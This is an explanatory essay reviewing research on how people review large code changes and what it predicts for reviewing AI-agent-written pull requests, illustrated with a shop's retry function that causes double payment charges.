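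Several reviewers said that agreeing on a solution with the author beforehand made their reviews more efficient, because they only had to check that the change matched the agreement. This is sensible if the agreed solution is right, but if author and reviewer have both forgotten that the bank's reply can get lost, this check won't reveal the omission.

### Four ways to limit a review

Reviewers differed in how much of a change they tried to understand, which the researchers call the scope of the review. They describe four scopes:

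| Scope | What the reviewer tries to understand | How this might look in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The whole change | They work through all 400 lines |
| Focused | Certain aspects, such as the overall logic or their own specialty | They check only how the code stores retries in the database |
| Partial | Some sections, sometimes because they stop early | They read four of the nine files |
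| Shallow | The change in outline only | They rely on the tests and on who else is reviewing it |

Reviewers can limit what they try to understand without being careless. They often see the same pull request several times, so they can leave a question for the next round as long as they answer it before they approve. They can also ask the author or rely on a colleague who knows the area better. The researchers argue that what the author and reviewers understand together can matter more than whether any one reviewer understands everything.

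This works only if the reviews together cover the whole change. One participant was willing to leave unfamiliar code to "another reviewer who can go a little bit deeper than me", but 11 of the 25 changes had only one reviewer. When there are two reviewers, each may assume that the other has looked at the payment code. Later rounds of review can also miss code. One reviewer ignored files without comments when returning to a pull request, which is reasonable only if someone read those files properly the first time.

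For very large changes, one team lead said he relied on continuous integration (CI), which runs a project's tests automatically: "If the PR is really really big, I trust in the CI." He took passing tests to mean that the change hadn't affected existing behaviour. The researchers did not see him do this with a huge change, because the two changes he reviewed in the study had 2 and 250 lines. If he does work this way, he examines the largest changes least closely and depends on the tests to catch what he misses.

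The paper doesn't report how many of the 25 reviews had each scope, so it doesn't show how common shallow reviews are. They are probably more common in everyday work than in the study. The participants were unusually good reviewers who had agreed to let researchers watch them, and one said being watched had possibly made him more thorough than usual. Only five of the 25 reviews ended in approval, and the rest ended in comments or requests for changes. At the company He and colleagues studied, most pull requests had no human review with a written comment, even before the number of pull requests doubled.

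Even these reviewers were short of time. The recordings total 14 hours and 42 minutes, or about 35 minutes per review, including the interviews afterwards. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer can cover about 117 lines in 35 minutes.

### From reading in order to reading by difficulty

Reviewers mostly read small changes from top to bottom. With larger changes, they either sorted the code by difficulty or divided it into parts that they reviewed separately.

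Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues put the shift at around 176 changed lines in six files. This threshold is approximate because they ordered the reviews mainly by number of files. One reviewer divided up a change of 250 lines in three files, while another read a change of 79 lines in twelve files by difficulty. The number of files may therefore matter as much as the number of lines. The shop's change exceeds both 176 lines and six files.

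Some reviewers who read by difficulty dealt with the easy parts first so that they could concentrate on the rest. The others started with the core of the change and followed the data and the order of execution to see how the rest of the code used it. Reviewers took this second approach in only two of the 25 reviews. It is more like the systematic strategy, and in the shop it would give the reviewer a reason to follow the call to `charge`.

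They considered complex logic, chains of events and parallel processing hard to review. Their examples of easy code included auto-generated files, standard boilerplate, tests, documentation, established patterns, renamed items and small changes to logic. Most of these are reasonable choices, but small changes to logic can be risky. For example, changing `>=` to `>` in the shop's retry limit gives customers a fourth retry.

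Code written by an agent differs from the auto-generated files that reviewers can often skim, though it would be easy to put both in the same category. The 34,520-line change in the study was so long because it included one such file, a large configuration file generated by a program. Reviewers can often skim these files because a tool produces them by fixed rules, so they can check the tool or its input instead. An agent doesn't work by fixed rules in this sense, and its code can contain the same logical errors as a person's.

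Reviewers who divided a change into chunks did so by file, by commit (a set of edits the author saved together), by function or by earlier comment. This reduces how much they have to remember at once, but they can lose sight of how the parts interact. In two reviews, the reviewer made up for this by reading the whole change in order at the end. One of these reviews covered 421 changed lines in eight files, the closest match to the shop's pull request. Its reviewer had seen the change before and alternated between reading in order and reading in chunks before approving it.

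Baum and Schneider report similar difficulties in *On the Need for a New Generation of Code Review Tools*, based on interviews with 24 professionals at 19 companies. Large changes were among the most common complaints. One interviewee said that with such a big pile to review, "you probably don't approach the review with the needed quality in mind". Another had learned to sense which files were relevant but worried that the ones he skipped might contain something important. Reviewers have to decide what to skip before they know what is in it. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues couldn't tell how often their participants chose badly, because nobody knew which faults the changes contained.

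### Files at the end of the list

Baum and Schneider found that when reviewers can't find a good order themselves, they often use the one their tool provides. Most tools list files alphabetically, regardless of risk. In the shop's pull request, `retry.py` would probably come late in the list because its name begins with "r".

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether a file's position affects how it is reviewed. They first looked at 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that later files received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test. Reviewers may have already made the same point about an earlier file, so fewer comments doesn't necessarily mean less attention.

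They then ran an experiment in which 106 people reviewed five short files. Without telling participants, they planted one fault in the first file and another in the last, and they swapped those two files for about half the participants.

One fault closely resembled the shop's. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received a discount, but the code tested for `membershipLevel > 2`, which left out level 2. The other fault was a missing `break`, which made the program continue into code meant for a different case.

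| Fault | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the boundary fault were 34 to 22 when its file came first and 18 to 32, or 64% lower, when it came last. The difference for the missing `break` was small enough to be due to chance. The files were on participants' screens for an average of 8.58 minutes when they came first and 6.09 minutes when they came last, although participants weren't necessarily reading a file while it was visible.

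The experiment is good evidence that order can matter, because participants were randomly assigned an order. It doesn't show that order always matters, since only one of the two faults gave a clear result. The researchers also made sure that the first and last files were unconnected, so participants had less reason to jump between files than they would in most real changes. Even when the boundary fault was in the first file, with the correct rule in a comment just above it, 39% of participants missed it. That figure includes only people who completed the whole experiment, and excludes anyone who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review.

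After the researchers showed participants the boundary fault, 72.6% said its place in the list had made no difference to whether they found it. This supports Spinellis's doubts about whether reviewers can judge their own reviews.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the effect in 330,343 pull requests with more than one file. Each additional file reduced a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. By that estimate, a file's odds of receiving a comment are about half as high in a nine-file pull request as in a two-file one.

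Their evidence on missed faults is much weaker. They presumed that a review had missed a fault in a file if the next pull request to change that file included a bug fix there, which they identified by words such as "fix" or "error". The share of files with a presumed missed fault rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth, and the correlation with position was close to zero. The measure probably also picks up faults that were already there or arose later, because by this measure reviewers missed a fault in more than half the files.

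Many reviewers don't follow the listed order anyway. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) looked for other orders in GitHub reviews, and Rahman and colleagues cite its finding that 44.6% of reviewers didn't go alphabetically. They often started with the largest changes, the files closest to the description, or the tests. Starting with the riskiest file is an easy improvement, and a change's author can help by saying which file that is. But no order of the nine files would lead the shop's reviewer to the cause of the double charge, because `bank.py` isn't one of them.

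## What the research predicts for agent pull requests, and how the predictions fare

The older research doesn't just explain how one reviewer could miss the problem in `bank.py`. It also implies which changes reviewers will understand least, which faults they will miss and which reviewers will do best. Five of these predictions are specific enough to turn out wrong:

| Prediction | Finding behind it | Result that would refute it | Evidence from 2025–2026 |
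|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers understand less of a change as it grows | Careful reading is slow, and reviewers divide up or skim large changes | Reviewers explain a 600-line change, and find its faults, as well as they do with a 60-line one | Mixed |
| Missed faults cluster where a change depends on code outside the diff | In the Littman experiment, programmers who read only what seemed relevant changed the program less successfully | Reviewers find a fault just as often when the code that reveals it is outside the diff | Untested |
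| Faults survive more often in conventional-looking code | Beacons make people study code less closely | Reviewers find the same fault equally often in conventional and unusual code | Untested |
| Reviewers who know the system understand more in the same time | People who know the surrounding code need less time to build context | Newcomers with the same amount of time explain the change's effects equally well | Mixed |
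| A prompting developer understands more than a second reviewer but less than an author | Developers have much less trouble with their own code than with other people's | The prompting developer does no better than the second reviewer, or no worse than the author | Supported for small tasks |

"Supported" means researchers measured understanding and found what the theory predicts. "Mixed" means the results disagree or have more than one plausible reading. "Untested" means there seems to be no study of the predicted outcome. The grades apply only to agent-written code, and some predictions have better evidence for code that people wrote.

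### Whether reviewers take less care with AI code

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers are careless when they think an AI wrote the code, which is not one of the predictions. The study tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. In two of the files, a comment attributed some of the code to a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave the supposed prompt. In fact, people had written all the code before ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot came out. Some participants saw the same lines with the label and others saw them without it, so the code itself couldn't explain differences in how the two groups read those lines.

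The researchers measured fixations, in which the eye rests on one spot for more than a fifth of a second, and saccades, the jumps between fixations. They treated the length of the jumps as a sign of thoroughness, since short jumps suggest reading line by line and long ones suggest skimming.

Participants spent more time fixating on code with the label. The largest increase was 60%, or about 15 seconds, on a 25-line segment. On a six-line segment with nested conditions, the increase was a third, or about five seconds, and on very simple code the time hardly differed. The average length of the jumps didn't change.

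This counts against a general claim of careless review, because careless reviewers should have skimmed the labelled code or spent less time on it, and these reviewers did neither. It also fits what practitioners report, since most of the 239 surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* said they had lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests.

However, the researchers highlighted the labelled code on the screen, which may have drawn some of the extra attention. Participants also knew that an eye tracker was recording them and may have been more careful than usual. More importantly, the researchers planted faults in the files but didn't measure whether participants found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time improved the reviews or was spent rereading the same lines without learning anything new.

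The experiment can't test whether understanding falls as changes grow, because all four files were about the same length. They were also well below the size at which the reviewers observed by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues stopped reading from top to bottom. If reviewers do spend longer on each line of AI code, a careful reviewer with limited time could leave more of a long pull request unread when it comes from an agent than when it comes from a colleague.

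### What comments and approval times measure

Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly rely on what GitHub records about each pull request. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined agents' pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). They also compared agents' and people's pull requests in projects that had both:

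| | Agents, all projects | Agents, projects with both | People, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| A person took part | 16% | 30% | 31% |

The last two columns suggest that much of the difference in the first column comes from differences between the projects. When agents and people worked on the same projects, someone took part in reviewing about three in ten pull requests from each group.

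People did take part differently in agents' pull requests. In the projects with both agent and human pull requests, 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 2% on people's. Among pull requests in which a person took part, agents' received an average of about 1.4 review comments and people's about 2.4, leaving out comments addressed to automated tools. The gap could mean shallower review, or it could partly reflect how Duma and colleagues counted. They didn't count instructions to agents as direct review, although telling an agent to correct the retry limit takes as much understanding as asking a colleague to do it. They also didn't adjust for the size of the change.

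He and colleagues did allow for size and found that AI-authored pull requests received slightly more human comments. They didn't separate instructions to agents from other comments, so the two studies may be compatible.

Comment counts are a weak measure of understanding, because reviewers may understand a change and say nothing, or comment on one they don't understand. Duma and colleagues had to count approvals without comments as no review, because the records don't show whether anyone read the code. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that agents' pull requests without any comments were merged into popular Python projects, although they substantially increased complexity and the number of code quality issues. Perhaps nobody looked at them, or a maintainer looked and decided that these problems didn't matter.

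AI tools have made review comments even harder to interpret, because a comment posted by a person doesn't always show what that person understood. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 39% and 46%, depending on the type of use, had AI generate review comments with a person still involved.

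*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found similar review times for agents' and people's pull requests, whereas at the company in He and colleagues' study, AI-authored ones took about 20% longer to approve. These approval times include waiting, so they don't measure how long reviewers spent reading.

The evidence from review rounds is also unclear. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code in an analysis of 278,790 review conversations. A study by He and colleagues found no difference. An extra round might mean that the reviewer understood the code well enough to object, or that the agent misunderstood the first objection.

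To measure understanding, researchers would have to ask reviewers to explain a change, predict its effects or find faults the researchers have already located. Repository data can show where reviewers are active, but only such experiments can settle most of the predictions.

### Larger changes

The best description of how developers deal with large agent-written changes comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of 17 developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, conducted in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years of programming experience and used agents every day. They were mainly checking work they had delegated themselves, so they were closer to the shop's prompting developer than to its second reviewer.

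They rarely watched agents work and did most of their checking afterwards. Several coped with the volume by "eyeballing" the code, the agent's stated reasons or its summary of the changes. One looked at the signature of every method (its name, inputs and output) before submitting code, and asked the agent about any method that seemed unnecessary. Another asked the agent to trace all the function calls in large pull requests and draw a diagram of how data moved between the functions.

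A diagram like this could help the shop's reviewer if it followed `last_try` from `retry.py` into the key that `charge` builds, because the diff leaves out that connection. But a diagram that stopped at the call to `charge` would look just as complete, and the reviewer would notice the gap only if they already knew about the key. Summaries have the same weakness, since a reader can't tell from a summary alone what the agent left out.

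The developers also tried to keep changes small by splitting work into pieces that affected fewer files, partly because the results were easier to review. Some complained that they had to review everything again whenever an agent corrected something, in case it had changed other parts too. If the reviewer of the shop's pull request did this, two rounds of corrections would turn 400 lines of reading into 1,200.

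But not everyone skimmed. One developer said, "I read every single line," because colleagues on a larger system relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Another checked agents' additions to existing software more strictly than a person's. So size isn't the only thing that affects how deeply people review. We can't tell from the interviews how much it matters, because the researchers didn't observe the reviews or measure how much people read.

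Repository studies agree that the size of a change matters, but not necessarily in the way the theory predicts. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, summarises work by Destefanis and colleagues, who found that larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent they examined. If reviewers gave up on large changes and approved them, we would expect larger changes to be merged more often. Reviewers may instead reject changes they can't understand, which would be sensible. Larger changes may also contain more problems.

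Rahman and colleagues found that, in pull requests generally, each file attracts fewer comments as the number of files rises. Bosu and colleagues, cited by Farrag, had earlier found that the share of useful comments falls as a change touches more files. Both results fit the prediction that larger changes get shallower reviews, and they make it likely that this holds for agent-written code too. The evidence is mixed because the studies of agents' pull requests measured merging and comments, and a reviewer who rejects a change because it is too big to understand affects both.

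### Faults that depend on code outside the diff

Reviewers sometimes look beyond the diff. Farrag analysed 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories and found that 6.5% named an existing item outside the change. For example, one reviewer of an agent's documentation edit suggested highlighting a different function, which was defined in a file the agent hadn't touched.

Comments that named outside code were more common in larger repositories. Their odds rose by a factor of 1.35 for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. For example, if 6.5% of comments in one repository named outside code, about 8.6% would do so in a repository with ten times as many code files. People's pull requests showed a similar pattern, with no robust difference from agents' pull requests.

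The 6.5% is probably too low, because Farrag's method recognised only references that named an item, and missed many of those. Reviewers may also open another file, find nothing wrong and say nothing about it. But someone can also name a function from memory without opening its file. The figure therefore shows that reviewers bring some knowledge of the wider system to agents' pull requests, but not how many faults they miss there. For example, a reviewer who pointed out a helper function that the agent should have reused would count towards the 6.5% even if they never looked at `charge`.

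Khojah and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this prediction either, because they removed code that depended on other files. Some of their participants believed that an AI's logical errors are more likely to appear where parts of a system meet than within a single part, but this opinion wasn't based on a count of faults. If those participants are right, agents' faults are concentrated where, according to the theory, reviewers are weakest.

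Researchers could use the shop's code to test the effect of leaving relevant code out of the diff. They would give every reviewer the same retry function with the same double-charge fault. For half of the reviewers, the diff would also include `charge`, as if the agent had just written it. For the others, `charge` would be in an unchanged file they could open. The fault would be equally hard to understand in both versions, so a difference in how many reviewers found it would come from whether the diff included `charge`.

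### Faults in conventional-looking code

A game developer in Khojah and colleagues' study said that if a person had written strangely complex code, "there's probably a reason behind it," but in a function written by an AI it would stand out immediately. If other reviewers think the same way, odd-looking agent code gets extra scrutiny, but the `>` in the shop's tidy retry function doesn't. The theory predicts that a fault will survive review under these conditions.

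Reviewers' beliefs about AI could add to the problem. Participants with relatively high trust in AI tended to expect its code to have fewer logical errors and more problems with style or consistency, and they adjusted their reviews accordingly. Someone who checks mainly for style will find little wrong with the shop's function. Participants with less trust expected more logical errors and focused on them, so they might do better.

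Review comments can show which problems reviewers notice, but not which they miss. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes an analysis in which Haider and Zimmermann sorted 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests into 12 themes. Functional correctness was the most common theme, according to Farrag. But Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, found that reviewers of agents' code mainly raised issues of evolvability, meaning how easy the code is to understand and change. Given this difference, the first finding isn't enough to show that reviewers are good at seeing past a tidy surface.

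The two findings may not conflict. Cynthia and colleagues' evolvability group combines several categories, such as documentation, naming and code organisation, which could together outnumber comments on correctness even if correctness was the largest single theme. Neither study compared faults in conventional code with the same faults in unusual code, so the prediction remains untested.

*The Quiet Contributions* gives a reason to doubt that a tidy appearance matters much in practice. If projects merge agents' code without comment even when it is complex and has obvious quality issues, faulty code can get merged without looking conventional. Beacons would then matter mainly where someone reads the code.

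### Reviewers who know the system

Cynthia and colleagues also compared experienced and less experienced contributors to the same kinds of projects. They examined 9,427 merged or closed pull requests written by agents. They measured a developer's experience as the share of a project's pull requests that the developer had written or reviewed. Roughly the top fifth counted as core developers, and the rest as peripheral.

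Core developers participated slightly more in review discussions. They more often suggested a different solution, while peripheral developers paid more attention to how the code was organised. Peripheral developers were also more likely to merge agents' code without running any automated checks.

The suggestions of other solutions are the most interesting for comprehension, because a reviewer usually needs an ideal solution in mind to suggest a better one. Knowing the system plausibly makes this easier. But the difference could also come from authority, since a newcomer may see a better approach and not feel entitled to propose it.

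The comparison has other limits. Only 1,501 of the 6,819 merged pull requests had any review comments. Core developers also used agents more for documentation and tests, so the two groups weren't reviewing the same mix of changes. Most importantly, nobody measured how long the reviews took, and the prediction is about what people understand in the same amount of time.

Evidence about human-written code is stronger. Farrag cites work by Thongtanunam and colleagues in which modules had more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. Bosu and colleagues found that the share of reviewers' comments that were useful rose during their first year. There is no obvious reason why experienced reviewers should lose this advantage when an agent writes the change, because they still know the older code around it.

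Some developers in the interviews reviewed code without that knowledge. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that with an unfamiliar library, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another had an agent build a feature in Go, a language the developer hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." This was a complete review under the simple model, which counts lines, but someone so new to a language can judge little beyond whether the code looks plausible.

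### The developer who prompted for the change

Only the prediction about developers who prompt for code has been tested directly. Oertel and colleagues' fault-finding experiment produced the predicted order, and Balepur and colleagues' results mostly support the prediction that people understand code less well after prompting for it than after writing it. But the tasks were small, and the difference between writing and prompting was much less certain than the difference between prompting and seeing the code for the first time.

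Experienced developers describe the same loss. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that because an agent had created the code, "my understanding of it is very surface level". This developer had once spent a long time working out how to adjust a font size.

The predicted order applies to people with similar knowledge of the system. A second reviewer who maintains `bank.py` could easily understand the shop's change better than a newcomer who prompted for it. The average also does not show the large differences between developers who prompt agents, like those among the professionals in *Beyond the Prompt*.

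These differences matter because reviewers seem to rely on the prompting developer. Respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* gave more weight to that person's expertise, and to the size of the change, than to the usual signs of who wrote it. Expertise is reasonable to consider, but it doesn't show that the developer looked at this particular change. Asking the developer to explain what `charge` does on a second attempt would be a better check.

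### Other reasons for a shallow review

Reviewers may understand little of an agent's change for reasons other than how hard it is to understand. They may be short of time, think the change doesn't matter much, trust the tests, or have decided that reading the code isn't the best way to check it.

The evidence is strongest for workload. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell by almost half. Yet AI-authored pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month. This fits a shortage of time, which would affect all pull requests, better than it fits AI code being particularly hard to understand, which we would expect to produce a difference between the two groups.

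But workload and comprehension are hard to separate, because understanding code takes most of a reviewer's time. A reviewer with twice as many pull requests can keep up by understanding each one less well. Extra time would help reviewers understand the changed lines, but perhaps not `bank.py`, which they may see no reason to open.

People also put less effort into checking code when little depends on it. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues let agents work almost unchecked on prototypes. One was happy to let the agent "run wild" on something needed only for a demonstration. This is a sensible way to save effort, so a large number of lightly reviewed pull requests isn't necessarily a sign of danger. Records like those Duma and colleagues used don't show which changes mattered.

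Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, tested something similar by having 37 students review six patches to a Java charting program. The researchers varied whether each patch was labelled high or low priority. The label changed how long students took, and they put more visual effort into high-priority patches, but it didn't affect whether they accepted them. Students also rated high-priority patches as better, although the researchers had controlled for quality. These results need caution because the paper's method section includes a description of a different experiment, and because a mistake in an urgent patch wouldn't always be serious.

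Trust in tests could explain shallow review even when the stakes are high. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that test results were easier to go through than code. An earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, cited by Khojah and colleagues, found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they thought a patch was machine-generated. However, respondents to *Plausible Is Not Enough* said their own independent reasoning mattered more to them than tests before they approved AI-authored changes. They may have been describing what they think reviewers should do, or they may work differently from the participants in the other two studies.

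Researchers could separate these explanations by varying one condition at a time. They could give reviewers of the shop's change 20 minutes or two hours, tell them that the code handles real payments or that it is a prototype, and show them passing tests or none. If most reviewers still missed the double charge when they had two hours, were told the payments were real and had no tests to rely on, limited comprehension would be the best explanation. If most of them found it, review conditions would matter more than the theory.

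The last explanation is that reading less is the right decision. Dhanorkar and colleagues apply bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention look for a good enough solution instead of the best one. One of their interviewees thought that if people took full responsibility for the tests, and the tests captured everything the software should do, nobody would need to look at the code. *Beyond the Prompt* offers some support, since the professionals who did well spent little time on source files and a lot of time trying out the application.

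This can be a good decision when the important behaviour is easy to see. Trying out a website will quickly reveal a broken button. But the shop's reviewer could test retries all day with a simulated bank that always replies, and never see a double charge. To think of testing a lost reply, someone has to know that replies can get lost, which they might learn from experience with payments or from reading the code.

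*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human reviews of agents' code turn into rubber-stamping because the code looks correct, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. It recommends that a separate agent review the code, and that people step in only when an agent reports uncertainty or the change exceeds a set level of risk. Some of the interviewed developers' comments fit the description of rubber-stamping, but the eye-tracking results suggest that rubber-stamping isn't inevitable, at least for short files.

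The proposal also depends on how well agents review. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers, found that the best systems caught about a third of known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78% of the time but detected only 8.1% of the defects, so a team could easily be satisfied with a reviewer that misses over 90% of them. Two of the three reviewing setups couldn't run code or use tools, and better setups may catch more. People miss many faults too, and the benchmark didn't measure how many of these defects they would have found.

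Setting a level of risk would help the shop if the rule covered any change that leads to a charge on a customer's card. A rule based only on which files changed would miss the problem, because the agent never edited `bank.py`.
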